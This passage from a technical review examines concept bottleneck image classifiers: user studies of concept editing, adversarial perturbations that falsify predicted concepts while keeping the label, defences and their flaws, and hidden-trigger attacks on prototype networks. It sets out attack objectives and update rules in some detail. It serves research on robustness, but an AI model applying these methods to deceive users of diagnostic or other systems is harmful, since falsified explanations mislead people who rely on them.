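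Seeing the concepts raised the players' accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with the better model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with the weaker one. Letting them change the concepts brought no significant further gain. When players had sliders but no saliency maps, those who edited the weaker model's concepts were more accurate than those who didn't (84.3% against 75.7%). With the better model, those who edited were slightly less accurate (83.8% against 86.6%). This fits the idea that editing helps when the model makes errors that a person can fix. But only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so, and they chose to edit rather than being assigned to.

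Players often used the sliders to explore the model instead of correcting it. In 160 of 243 edits, they moved a slider repeatedly or to an intermediate value. Simulated corrections don't include this kind of use. The slider design may have encouraged some of it because, as Bogani and colleagues point out, an intermediate value makes little sense for a yes-or-no fact about a card.

The second study by Furby and colleagues used a more realistic task. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each judged whether ten images showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model had 22 concepts and was right about seven of the ten images. All the doctors could edit the concepts. The seven who did so had an accuracy of 78.6%, compared with 78.0% for the other five.

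The doctors' edits generally made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not improve and tended to get worse as the doctors made more edits. Simulated corrections usually improve a model's predictions. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model gives the concepts different weights than a doctor would. With so few edited images, chance could also explain the result.

Furby and colleagues also conclude that editing helped the doctors trust the model to the right degree. On images where they edited concepts, the doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 66% of the time, close to its accuracy of 70%. On the other images they agreed 82% of the time. But a doctor can agree with a model at the right rate and still accept its wrong diagnoses and reject its right ones. Doctors also have more reason to edit the model's concepts when they already disagree with it.

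Neither study has all the comparisons needed to measure the effect of editing. In the Blackjack study, people played without help only in their first games, so their later improvement could have come from practice. The dermatology study didn't have doctors work without the model, with only its label, or with concepts they could see but not edit.

A larger study of melanoma diagnosis includes these three conditions but not editing. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested 116 clinicians with a model that diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two characteristics from a list. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, was 66.2% without help and 72.3% with the model's diagnosis. Adding the detected characteristics raised it to 73.2%, which was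 not a significant gain, but increased the clinicians' confidence by about 12% and their trust in the model by about 18%.

A follow-up study by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did report a gain. With explanations, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The dermatologists saw only the explanation the model was most confident about, which may have made it easier to use. But they always saw each image first without the explanation and later with it, so seeing the image twice may have contributed to the gain. The new model also predicted the diagnosis through a separate output, so its explanations no longer determined the diagnosis as they would in a strict bottleneck.

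### From six concepts to hundreds

Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people use the controls. Their two experiments cannot separate the first two conditions, because the sparrow task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts. The sparrow and Blackjack results suggest that the model's wrong labels also have to come from wrong concepts that the user can recognise.

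A person who rejects the model's label knows what to choose instead if there are only two possible answers, but not if there are 200, as with CUB's species. Six concepts also fit on a screen and take seconds to check, whereas the standard CUB list has 112 and the label-free ImageNet model has 4,505. Participants averaged fewer than one edit per sparrow, while in Shin and colleagues' simulation it took 12 well-chosen corrections to halve the error on CUB. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. Showing fewer concepts would reduce the work but hide any errors in the rest.

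The sparrow photographs were easier to check than most because the researchers kept only those that showed all six features. With other photographs, users will often be unsure, and an on-off switch doesn't let them express that. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) therefore collected graded human answers for CUB and found that training on uncertain labels may help models handle uncertain corrections.

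None of these studies tested people correcting label-free concepts, whose scores may not measure what their names say.

When the list of concepts is long, correcting the model once may be more practical than checking every image. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) has experts identify concepts the model should not use, then removes those concepts and retrains the model to rely on them less.

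## Adversarial images that change the predicted concepts

The participants in those studies dealt with errors the model made by itself, but an attacker who can alter an image before the model receives it can choose the errors. The attacker might target the label, but can also change only the predicted concepts and leave the label as it was. The model then gives its usual answer with a false explanation, and anyone who checks only the label finds nothing wrong.

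Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, ran the first systematic study of this attack on concept bottleneck models. In their leading example, perturbing a knee x-ray makes the model give a high score for bone spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone, without changing its predicted arthritis grade. They fear that a doctor who believes the score might prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for spurs that do not exist.

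The attack is possible because many different sets of concept scores lead to the same label. In the three-concept model from the first section, the scores (0.3, 0.6, 0.8) gave a margin of −0.4 and the label species B. Suppose they belong to a bird with a white throat and no stripes, and a perturbation changes them to (0.6, 0.9, 0.4). The margin becomes

2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.45,

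so the label is still species B, by almost the same margin. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the model now reports a striped breast that the bird lacks and misses its white throat. A single linear margin depends on only one direction in the space of concept scores. With k concepts, there are k − 1 other directions in which the scores can move without affecting the margin at all. Whether a small change to the pixels can produce such a move depends on the concept predictor g.

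### Three goals for the attacker

Let δ be the change to the image x. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises a goal G(δ) under three constraints:

- no pixel changes by more than ε;
- f(g(x + δ)) gives the same label as f(g(x));
- all pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

For yes-or-no concepts, G counts the concepts that cross the cut-off. Write S₊ for the targeted concepts that the model marks as present in the original image, and S₋ for those it marks as absent. With a cut-off of 0.5, the goals are:

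- erasure: Σ_{j∈S₊} 1[gⱼ(x + δ) < 0.5];
- introduction: Σ_{j∈S₋} 1[gⱼ(x + δ) ≥ 0.5];
- confounding: the sum of the two.

Both sums in the printed formula for confounding run over the present concepts. This must be a mistake, because a concept that is already present cannot be introduced.

A count changes in whole-number steps, so it has no useful gradient. Sinha and colleagues therefore use the concept scores instead. Their search combines a term that pushes the targeted scores up or down with a term that keeps the output for the current label high. Each step changes every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that improves the total. The search stops when the label changes, when a pixel reaches the limit ε, or after a set number of steps. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so these results do not cover an attacker who can only submit images and see the outputs.

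For birds, the perturbation limit ε was 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 51 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with 4 levels for the barely noticeable change in the first section. The limits for the other two datasets were 30 and 10, presumably out of 255. The exact strength of the attack is uncertain. Sinha and colleagues list a step size of 0.0001 and at most 1,000 steps for erasure, which could move a pixel by no more than 0.1. Yet when they raised ε from 0.2 to 0.4, success on birds rose from 65% to 99%, so at least some runs must have used other settings.

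### How often the attacks succeed

The experiments used CUB, the OAI x-rays and ConceptMNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with 12 concepts: "is a 0" to "is a 9", the presence of curved lines and the presence of straight lines. Sinha and colleagues drew 500 random test images from each dataset. They excluded images for which the model predicted the wrong label, birds and digits with a concept accuracy of 60% or less, and x-rays with a concept error of 0.6 or more. The success rates therefore apply to images on which the model had been working, although 60% is a low threshold for birds, since most of them lack most of the attributes.

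For erasure, they attacked each present concept with a separate perturbation. X-ray concepts are graded instead of present or absent, so an X-ray concept counted as erased if its score moved by more than 2. For introduction, the percentage is the number of new concepts relative to the number the model originally marked as present. For confounding on CUB, they measured overlap as the number of concepts reported both before and after the attack, divided by the number reported in either case.

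| Model and attack | Erased, CUB | Erased, OAI | Introduced, CUB | Overlap after confounding, CUB | Average change after confounding, OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, ordinary attack on the label | 1% | 0% | 8% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Joint, attack on the concepts | 66% | 62% | 33% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Sequential, attack on the concepts | 56% | 54% | 30% | 0.23 | 1.06 |

An attacker could remove about two thirds of the concepts reported for a bird, one at a time, without changing the predicted species. Of all the concepts the joint model predicted before or after a confounding attack, only a fifth were predicted both times.

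The 1% figure for an ordinary label attack understates how vulnerable the concepts are to such attacks. In the experiment described in the introduction, the same kind of attack was allowed more steps and left only 77% of the original bird concepts in place. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) similarly found that label attacks change the concepts inside standard networks, and that strong attacks replace some of them.

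Sinha and colleagues conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to attack, because the label loss can tie the concept scores to spurious cues. The erasure results fit this explanation, with the largest gap on the digits (67% against 44%). The confounding results on OAI do not, because the attack moved the sequential model's scores by 1.06 on average and the joint model's by only 0.57. The smallest shift in any concept was also larger in the sequential model (0.35 against 0.13), so a hospital that chose sequential training for safety would have been more vulnerable to this attack.

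Another problem with the CUB comparison is that Sinha and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.001 in the joint model, a tenth of what Koh and colleagues had used. The resulting model got 13% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% in the original work and 7% for their own sequential model. Some of the joint model's weakness may come from this low weight.

How hard the attack is to notice depends on the task. If someone removes the concept "is a 4" from a digit that the model still labels 4, the explanation contradicts the label. On CUB, a simple program could compare the reported concepts with the voted list for the predicted species. This check doesn't work for knee x-rays, because findings vary among knees with the same grade. A radiologist would have to look for the bone spur in the image, which the concept score was meant to make unnecessary.

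### Training on attacked images

Sinha and colleagues propose adversarial training aimed at the concepts as a defence. They argue that the training data leave gaps. For example, a dataset has many photographs of birds with black wings, but not of every size and shape of such birds. An attacker can push an image into a region that g's training data did not cover. Their method fills some of these gaps with perturbed copies of the training images.

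For each image, an inner loop starts from x̃ = x and repeats

x̃ ← x̃ + η · sign(∇L(g(x̃), c)),

where η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the image. Each step makes the concept predictions worse, while the copy stays within ε of the original. An outer loop then updates the model to lower

L(f(g(x)), y) + λL(g(x), c) + αL(g(x̃), c).

The last term trains g to predict the same concepts for the altered copy as for the original. The pseudocode in the appendix instead uses the label loss on the altered copy, so anyone who reimplements the method has to choose between the two. The "hybrid" version trains only g for the first half of training, then both parts of the model for the second half.

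| Model | Erased, CUB | Erased, OAI | Wrong species, CUB | Error in grade, OAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 62% | 19% | 0.38 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 54% | 21% | 0.40 |
| Joint, defended | 32% | 5% | 27% | 0.44 |
| Hybrid, defended | 23% | 1% | 28% | 0.45 |

The defence greatly reduced erasure but increased some errors, which Sinha and colleagues understate when they describe the errors of the defended and ordinary models as similar. The defended hybrid model misidentified 28% of the birds, a third more than the undefended one. It also got 18% of the bird concepts wrong on unaltered images, up from 11%. On OAI, the concept scores became slightly more accurate, but the grades became less accurate.

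It is unclear whether the defense helps against attacks that introduce concepts on CUB, because two tables give different success rates against the defended hybrid model in the same setting, 23% and 7%. The 23% looks too high, since larger perturbations succeeded only 12% and 14% of the time. But the 7% is listed with a 61% share of retained concepts, which matches an entry in the confounding table, so it may have been copied from there.

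It is not known whether the defence would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could use more steps, several random starting points, a different loss, or perturbations computed on another model, but Sinha and colleagues tested none of these. They reran the same attack with larger perturbation limits. Erasure against the defended bird model rose from 23% at ε = 0.2 to 31% at 0.4 and 36% at 0.5. On OAI, it stayed at 1% when they doubled the limit from 10 to 20.

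These modest increases may mean that the attack is too weak. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle, since no pixel is more than 0.5 away from the middle of the scale. An attack allowed to make changes that large should be able to remove most of a bird's features, even while preserving the label. If it erases only 36% of the concepts, it is probably missing perturbations that would erase more. Adversarial training can cause this by making the gradient less informative without making the model much more robust. The 23% is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

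Sinha and Zhang mention one later defence, a 2025 design that uses a factor network to limit attacks. They also mark concept embedding models as robust to perturbations but report no adversarial test of them. Such a test would be useful because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that these models perform poorly on images with ordinary noise, even after a person has corrected their concepts.

### Attacks computed on the concept scores

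Some researchers work directly with the concept scores instead of the image and ask how far the scores must move to change the label. When the label predictor f is linear and there are two classes, the shortest distance is the absolute value of the margin divided by the Euclidean norm of the weight vector w.

In the three-concept model, w is (2, −1.5, 0.5), and its length is √6.5, or 2.55. After the birdwatcher's correction, the scores were (1, 0.6, 0.8) and the margin was 1.0. The nearest point where the label changes is 1.0/2.55 = 0.39 away, at about (0.69, 0.83, 0.72). Lowering only the striped-breast score would take a change of 0.5, which is more than the 0.39 needed when all three scores move. Before the correction, the margin was −0.4 and the distance was only 0.16.

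Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, extends this measure to many classes. If the model predicts class y from the scores c, the distance to class t is

d_t = [(w_y − w_t)·c + b_y − b_t] / ‖w_y − w_t‖,

where w and b are the weights and constant term for each class. The smallest d_t is the distance d to the nearest change of label. Its reciprocal is the "attackability" of the image, which is 2.55 in the example.

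Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds the term −ln(1 + d²), weighted by λₛ, to the training loss. Lowering this term increases d, which moves the nearest change of label further away. The experiments used 15 of CUB's species, all 312 attributes and a linear label predictor.

| λₛ | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
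| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |

According to the abstract, SPECTRA raises the distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but no single model did both. The setting that gave a distance of 4,249.58 lost 10.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the setting that Sridhar recommends, λₛ = 0.083, gave a distance of 14.30.

The larger figure is also impossible as a distance between concept scores. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of scores can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest change of label were further away than that, every possible set of scores would get the same label, and the model would be right about one time in 15. The model is right 61.6% of the time, so it must give different labels to different images, and every image must be within 17.7 of a boundary. The column's heading calls the values "relative", but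 they are not in a different unit, because they are the reciprocals of the average attackability scores.

The fault may lie in a second formula, which Sridhar uses to account for all the classes at once. It moves the scores to a point where the target class leads every other class by exactly the same small amount. A larger lead over some classes would also work, so the formula can move the scores much further than necessary. It also doesn't account for the limits of 0 and 1.

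Even a distance of 14.30 is hard to believe. Two birds with different labels can be that far apart only if their scores differ as much as if 204 of the 312 attributes had switched completely between absent and present. Most birds lack most attributes, so few pairs of species could differ that much.

If the distance were real, it would make the label harder to change through a user's corrections as well as through an attacker's changes to the concepts. Correcting one concept moves the scores by at most 1, and correcting n concepts moves them by at most √n. With the nearest change of label 14.30 away, a user would have to correct at least 205 concepts before the label could change. Sridhar did not test corrections.

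Sridhar also tries to prove that a larger distance between concept scores makes attacks on pixels harder. Sridhar starts from a sound bound. If changing the image by some amount never changes the concept scores by more than L times that amount, then a concept change of size ‖δ_c‖ needs an image change of at least ‖δ_c‖/L. In the theorem, Sridhar goes further and states that the larger of two concept changes always needs a larger image change, by at least 1/L times the difference between them.

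This does not follow. Suppose one unit of image change can raise the striped-breast score by 0.1, and one unit of a different image change can raise the white-throat score by 1. Then L = 1. Raising the first score by 0.1 takes a full unit of image change, while raising the second by 0.2 takes only 0.2 units, so the larger concept change is easier to produce. The bound gives a separate minimum image change for each concept change and can't be used to compare them. The minimum is also of little use without a value for L, which can be very large in a deep network.

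The direct evidence that SPECTRA resists pixel perturbations consists of two photographs of albatrosses. In both, a perturbation changed the ordinary model's label but not SPECTRA's. Two chosen examples cannot establish a success rate. SPECTRA also does not defend against the attacks of Sinha and colleagues, because its extra loss term rewards a stable label, and an erasure attack already keeps the label stable.

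### Named concepts and prototypes

Concept bottleneck models may still be harder to manipulate than other models described as interpretable. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) argue this in *Birds look like cars* by comparing them with prototype networks, which explain a prediction by matching parts of the new image to stored pieces of training images. For example, a prototype network might classify a bird as a Least Auklet because its eye resembles that of an auklet in a training image.

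Baniecki and Biecek replaced the network's prototypes, which were stored pieces of bird photographs, with pieces of car photographs and fine-tuned the network. The best model still correctly identified 85.7% of the birds in CUB, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes. For one auklet, the strongest match was between the bird's eye and a car's headlight. In a second attack, they altered the training so that a small mark in the corner of a medical image would change the diagnosis, but the prototypes shown to the user would not reveal the mark.

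Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottlenecks to resist both attacks better. Training ties each concept to human labels rather than to a stored piece of an image, so nobody can swap a bird for a car at that stage. A user can also compare a named concept with the picture, which should make a hidden mark easier to detect. They recommend considering concept bottlenecks for applications where security matters, but ran no experiments on them. They also write that nobody had studied hidden triggers in such models, although *CAT* (2024) had done so by altering concepts in the training data.

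Their argument holds for the swap of prototypes, but it does not show that concept scores are trustworthy. Sinha and colleagues' attacks work on models with fully labelled concepts and need no access to the training. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes a related attack that does the reverse, altering an image so that the label changes but the predicted concepts stay the same.

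The protection is weaker still when no person has labelled the concepts. Baniecki and Biecek name automatic concept generation and labelling as a likely point of attack. The nonsense concepts in the section on faithfulness closely resemble their example with cars. Someone who controls such a model's concept list could presumably rename the concepts without reducing the model's accuracy much.

### Little evidence on label-free models

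Hardly anyone has tested label-free models with adversarial images. The method of Sinha and colleagues should carry over with few changes, because an attacker can compute gradients through the backbone and the concept layer as in any other network. Label-free concept scores have no cut-off between present and absent, so the attacker would have to define erasure by how much a score changes, as for the x-rays. Label-free training does not penalise scores that change easily.

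Lai, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test in *Faithful Vision-Language Interpretation via Concept Bottleneck Models*. They perturbed the label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues in three ways: they had GPT-3 replace 5% or 10% of the words in the concept list with synonyms, added random noise to the text vectors, and added random noise to the pixels. They measured the relative change in the concept vector, ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖, where c is the original vector and c′ is the perturbed one.

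| Relative change in concepts, CUB | Label-free model | With the remedy of Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of words replaced | 0.232 | 0.012 |
| Noise in text vectors | 0.143 | 0.011 |
| Noise in pixels | 0.171 | 0.010 |

Here too, the explanation changed while accuracy stayed close to 74%. But the noise was random, and Lai and colleagues say they are not measuring adversarial robustness. An attacker looks for the direction of change that does the most damage, and random noise rarely points in that direction.

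The pixel result is also odd because the noise was so small. Its standard deviation was 0.001, which is about a quarter of one step on the scale from 0 to 255 if the pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file could not store most of it. If so little noise really changed a trained model's concepts by 17%, the model would be useless as an explanation. New words in the concept list require refitting the concept layer from random weights. If Lai and colleagues also refitted it for the noise experiments, part of the change could come from the new starting weights. The similar figures for noise in the text vectors and in the pixels would fit this explanation.

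Their remedy trains a new concept layer whose most active concepts should largely match the original model's and stay the same when the concept scores are disturbed. Its predictions should also be close to the original ones and stable under the same disturbance. Like adversarial training, the method searches for the worst disturbance within a limit during training, but it disturbs the concept scores instead of the image, so it gives no guarantee about how much a change to the pixels can alter the scores. Stable scores can also be wrong. For example, if the original model's "boat" score responds to water, the new layer is trained to preserve that response.

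Research on sparse autoencoders, used here to find concepts inside language models, gives a more direct reason for concern, though it involves text rather than images. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) attacked these concepts. When they changed or added a single token (a word or part of one), only about 20% to 30% of a text's most active concepts remained. Even replacing one word with a synonym removed about 30% of them.

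Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples did much better on the altered texts. Their miss rate for broad properties, such as whether a request was harmful, rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. But Li and colleagues had designed the alterations to fool the autoencoder, not the classifiers, so this result does not show that human labels make concepts robust. An attack aimed at the classifiers could have caused many more misses.

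Discover-then-Name and AnyBottle build their bottlenecks from sparse autoencoders on image features, so they may have the same weakness. But attacks on images differ from attacks on text, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested autoencoders on CLIP and DINOv2 features by editing a chosen attribute in an image and checking whether the matching concept responded as expected. Adding more units to the autoencoder sometimes made the responses worse. These edits deliberately changed what the picture shows, so they don't test whether a concept stays stable under an adversarial change that leaves the relevant content the same.

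## Whether the bottleneck protects the final label

An attacker who changes the predicted concepts but not the label makes only the explanation wrong. A changed label matters more to someone who relies on the model's answer. A bottleneck might make such changes less likely, because a label that depends only on properties such as wing colour should be less sensitive to a strange background or a few altered pixels. Researchers have tested this on images with new backgrounds and on images altered by an attacker, with mixed results.

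### Familiar birds in new places

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test the effect of backgrounds. They cut each bird in CUB out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In the training images, each species was paired with a randomly chosen kind of place, so all robins might appear against the sky. They reshuffled the pairs for the test images, so a model that had learned to recognise robins by the sky would fail if the robins now appeared on grassy plains.

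| Wrong species in Koh and colleagues | Ordinary CUB | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs but clearly more accurate on the reshuffled ones. Koh and colleagues attribute this advantage to species sharing concepts. During training, each species appears against only one kind of background, so the background is an easy clue to the species. Every concept on their CUB list belongs to at least ten species, so birds with a striped breast appear against at least ten kinds of background, and no single background is a strong clue to stripes.

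Sharing concepts across species weakens their link to the background but does not remove it. Each species has its own kind of background and, after the majority vote, its own fixed list of concept values. A concept predictor g that recognises the background could therefore predict every concept correctly during training. This shortcut takes more learning than predicting the species directly from the background, but the models seem to have used it to some extent. Their concept error rose to about 7%, from about 3% on ordinary CUB, and they still misidentified nearly half of the birds.

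The comparison also leaves out the multitask network, so some of the advantage may come from the extra annotations instead of the bottleneck.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn against generalising from it. They expect a bottleneck to help when the background is more closely tied to the label than to the concepts, but they do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust. These figures also do not include any corrections from a user. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections on shifted images help some kinds of bottleneck much more than others.

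*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports 58.4% species accuracy on TravelingBirds, compared with 51.8% for the joint bottleneck. The energy-based model learns how concepts relate to one another and to the labels, and can use these relations to correct a doubtful concept prediction. The paper took the older models' figures from Koh and colleagues instead of retraining those models, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

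### When the background is on the concept list

A bottleneck offers little protection if its concept list includes the background. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset similar to TravelingBirds but simpler, with only two classes, land birds and water birds, on land or water backgrounds. Both the paper's Hoeffding model and an ordinary linear bottleneck relied on background concepts. Retraining them with only bird-related concepts raised accuracy on the combinations of bird and background that each model handled worst, by 13 points for the linear model and by 6 to 10 points for the Hoeffding model.

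Deleting the background concepts without retraining worked badly. In the Hoeffding model, accuracy on land birds over water rose by 39.7 points, but accuracy on water birds fell by 23.2 points over land and by 53.2 points over water. The model had learned to recognise water birds largely by the water, and without that information it presumably classified most birds as land birds.

Enouen and Galhotra, whose method removes unwanted concepts and then retrains the model, use the removed concepts to decide how much each training image should count. Suppose an expert rejects "beach" and "grass". The old model's scores for those concepts show roughly what background each training image has. A small classifier then learns to tell the real pairs of background scores and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If it gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image receives the weight

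u = η / (1 − η).

An image of a water bird on a beach, which is common in the real data, might have an η of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25, while a water bird on grass, which is rare, might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4. Retraining on the weighted images makes the background less useful for predicting the label. The method also adds pictures of unwanted concepts, such as bamboo, to images with the usual background. Worst-group accuracy improved by up to 26% across the tests.

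Label-free concept lists often contain backgrounds, because the standard prompts ask what usually surrounds an object. Listing such a shortcut at least makes it visible. Enouen and Galhotra point out that bottlenecks trained on human annotations can learn the same shortcuts, hidden inside other concepts.

### Attacks aimed at the label

An adversarial attack is a harder test than a new background because the attacker searches for the most damaging change. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) compared sequential and joint bottlenecks with a standard network on CUB and on ConceptMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added concepts. All three models had the same layers and differed only in their training. The main attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image step by step within a pixel limit ε, like the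 attack on concepts, but tries to make the correct label less likely.

The standard network was the most accurate on unaltered bird photographs and for ε between 0.0005 and 0.001. With larger perturbations, the sequential model was the most accurate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.005 is a little over one step on the scale from 0 to 255. At that ε, the sequential model was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the standard network. On the digits, its lead was 3.67 points.

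The narrow layer alone cannot explain the result on birds, because the joint model has the same layer and was less than two points better than the standard network. The sequential model beat the joint model by 9.03 points. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that in joint training, where the labels influence g, features that are easy to attack may reach the label predictor.

The bottlenecks' advantage disappeared when Rasheed and colleagues trained the models on attacked images. After this adversarial training, the standard network was about 9 points more accurate than the bottlenecks on attacked birds. It was also more robust to perturbations of sizes not used in training, and to two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which search for the smallest change that alters the label. On the digits, the results were closer and varied with the attack. Rasheed and colleagues suggest that a standard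 network adapts better because it is not confined to a fixed set of concepts.

They nevertheless conclude that bottlenecks are inherently more robust. This is true at best for models without a defence, and on the bird data only against the stronger perturbations. Someone who expects attacks would probably use adversarial training, and with that training the standard network did better in their results.

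Adding concepts did not steadily help either. Rasheed and colleagues extended the list of concepts for the digits with properties such as closed loops and intersecting lines. On attacked images, the joint model did about as badly as the standard network until they added the fourth new concept. It then overtook the sequential model, but its accuracy went up and down as the list grew further.

### Why the theory does not prove an advantage

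Rasheed and colleagues also offer two mathematical arguments. The first measures vulnerability by the size of the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes as the pixels change. For a bottleneck, the chain rule splits this into two factors:

gradient of f(g(x)) = (gradient of g at x) × (gradient of f at g(x)).

They argue that g discards irrelevant variation, so both factors are small and their product must be smaller than a standard network's gradient. The chain rule does not imply this, because they describe the standard network as a composition of the same two parts, and its gradient splits in the same way. The argument also depends on g ignoring irrelevant changes, which is the point in question, and the attacks on concepts in the previous section suggest that it often does not.

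Even if g changes slowly, the margin can change quickly when f has large weights. Suppose some change to the pixels raises the striped-breast score by 0.3. In the three-concept model that score has a weight of 2, so the margin moves by 0.6. A standard network without concepts is less sensitive if its margin moves by 0.5 under the same change.

The size of the gradient is also an incomplete measure of robustness, which depends on the gradient relative to the margin. Multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by ten makes its gradient ten times as large but doesn't change the label of any image, attacked or not.

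The second argument concerns information. Write X for the image, C for the concepts and Y for the label. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the image is known. Rasheed and colleagues examine

ΔI = H(Y | X, C) − H(Y | X)

and treat a negative value as a sign of a more reliable model. But the concepts are computed from the image, C = g(X), so someone who has the image learns nothing more from them. The two terms are equal and ΔI is zero for every possible g, including one that produces nonsense.

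They also show that the concepts cannot contain more information about the label than the image does. This limits how accurate the model can be but not how far an attacker can move the concept scores, so the 10.7-point lead is an experimental result without a proof.

### Altered birds from an image generator

The findings of Rasheed and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Sinha and colleagues, who found concept scores easy to attack. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the two groups measured different errors, wrong labels in Rasheed's case and wrong concepts in Sinha's. To compare kinds of change under controlled conditions, they used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent vector z, into a picture.

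Partway through the generator they inserted a layer of named concepts, each with one value for "present" and one for "absent". This gave them two ways to alter a picture:

- add a small amount of noise to z, which may change the shape, pose and everything else in the picture slightly;
- swap the two values of some concepts, so that the generator draws, for example, a bird without its white throat.

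A standard network and a post-hoc bottleneck, both using ResNet-50 as the image network, then classified each picture before and after the change. The researchers repeated this comparison on five random sets of 200 pictures for each of nine strengths of change.

| Labels changed by random alterations, CUB | Standard | Bottleneck | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 0.098 |
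| Latent noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 0.098 |
| One concept swapped | 42.7% | 45.0% | 0.098 |
| Five concepts swapped | 77.7% | 80.1% | 0.032 |

The bottleneck changed its answer slightly more often at all nine strengths. Each difference was statistically significant on its own, but running nine tests makes a false positive more likely. After a standard correction for this, only the difference for five swapped concepts remained significant. The p-value overstates the certainty of even that result, because the sets of pictures could overlap and the five repeats were therefore not fully independent.

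If the generator draws a bird with a different throat and wings, the altered bird may look more like another species, and a good classifier should then change its label. Zhang and colleagues treat the label for the original picture as correct for the altered one too, so these figures measure stability rather than accuracy.

On RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes and 18 annotated attributes, neither model changed more than 1% of its labels until the researchers swapped ten concepts.

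### What a certificate guarantees

Random alterations may miss the worst one. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used randomized smoothing, a method that gives a guarantee for every change up to a certain size. For one picture it works as follows:

1. Make 1,000 noisy copies of the latent vector and draw a picture from each.
2. Classify all 1,000 pictures and take the most frequent label as the answer.
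3. From the counts, work out a cautious lower limit p_A for the probability of that label and an upper limit p_B for its closest rival. If the limits overlap, give no answer.
4. Convert the gap between them into a radius R.

The formula for the last step is

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2, the radius is 0.084. With 95% confidence, no change to the latent vector smaller than this can alter the majority answer. The guarantee covers the majority vote, not the original classifier's answer to a single picture.

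When noise is applied to the concepts, it swaps each one with probability ρ, and the radius is the number of concepts an attacker can swap without changing the majority answer. Even a radius of 1 is hard to guarantee. With ρ = 0.1, a given concept keeps its original value in 90% of the noisy copies, but in only 10% once an attacker has swapped it. The guarantee has to cover the case where the top label's votes came mainly from copies with the original value. If one rival gets all the other votes, the top label therefore needs more than 94.4% of the votes to be safe against a single swap.

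With latent noise of σ = 0.1 on CUB, the standard network kept its original answer for 81.7% of the pictures and the bottleneck for 77.2%. The standard network also had a larger average radius, 0.103 compared with 0.092. For concept swaps, the average radius on CUB never exceeded 0.009 for either model, so the method offered almost no guarantee against even one swapped concept. On the original ten RIVAL-10 classes, the two models had nearly identical certificates, covering swaps of up to about three concepts.

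### Opposite results in the two spaces

Zhang and colleagues then attacked the whole chain of generator and classifier, using gradients to find the most damaging change to the latent vector or to the generator's concept values.

| Labels that survived the attack, CUB | Standard | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector, limit 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector, limit 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
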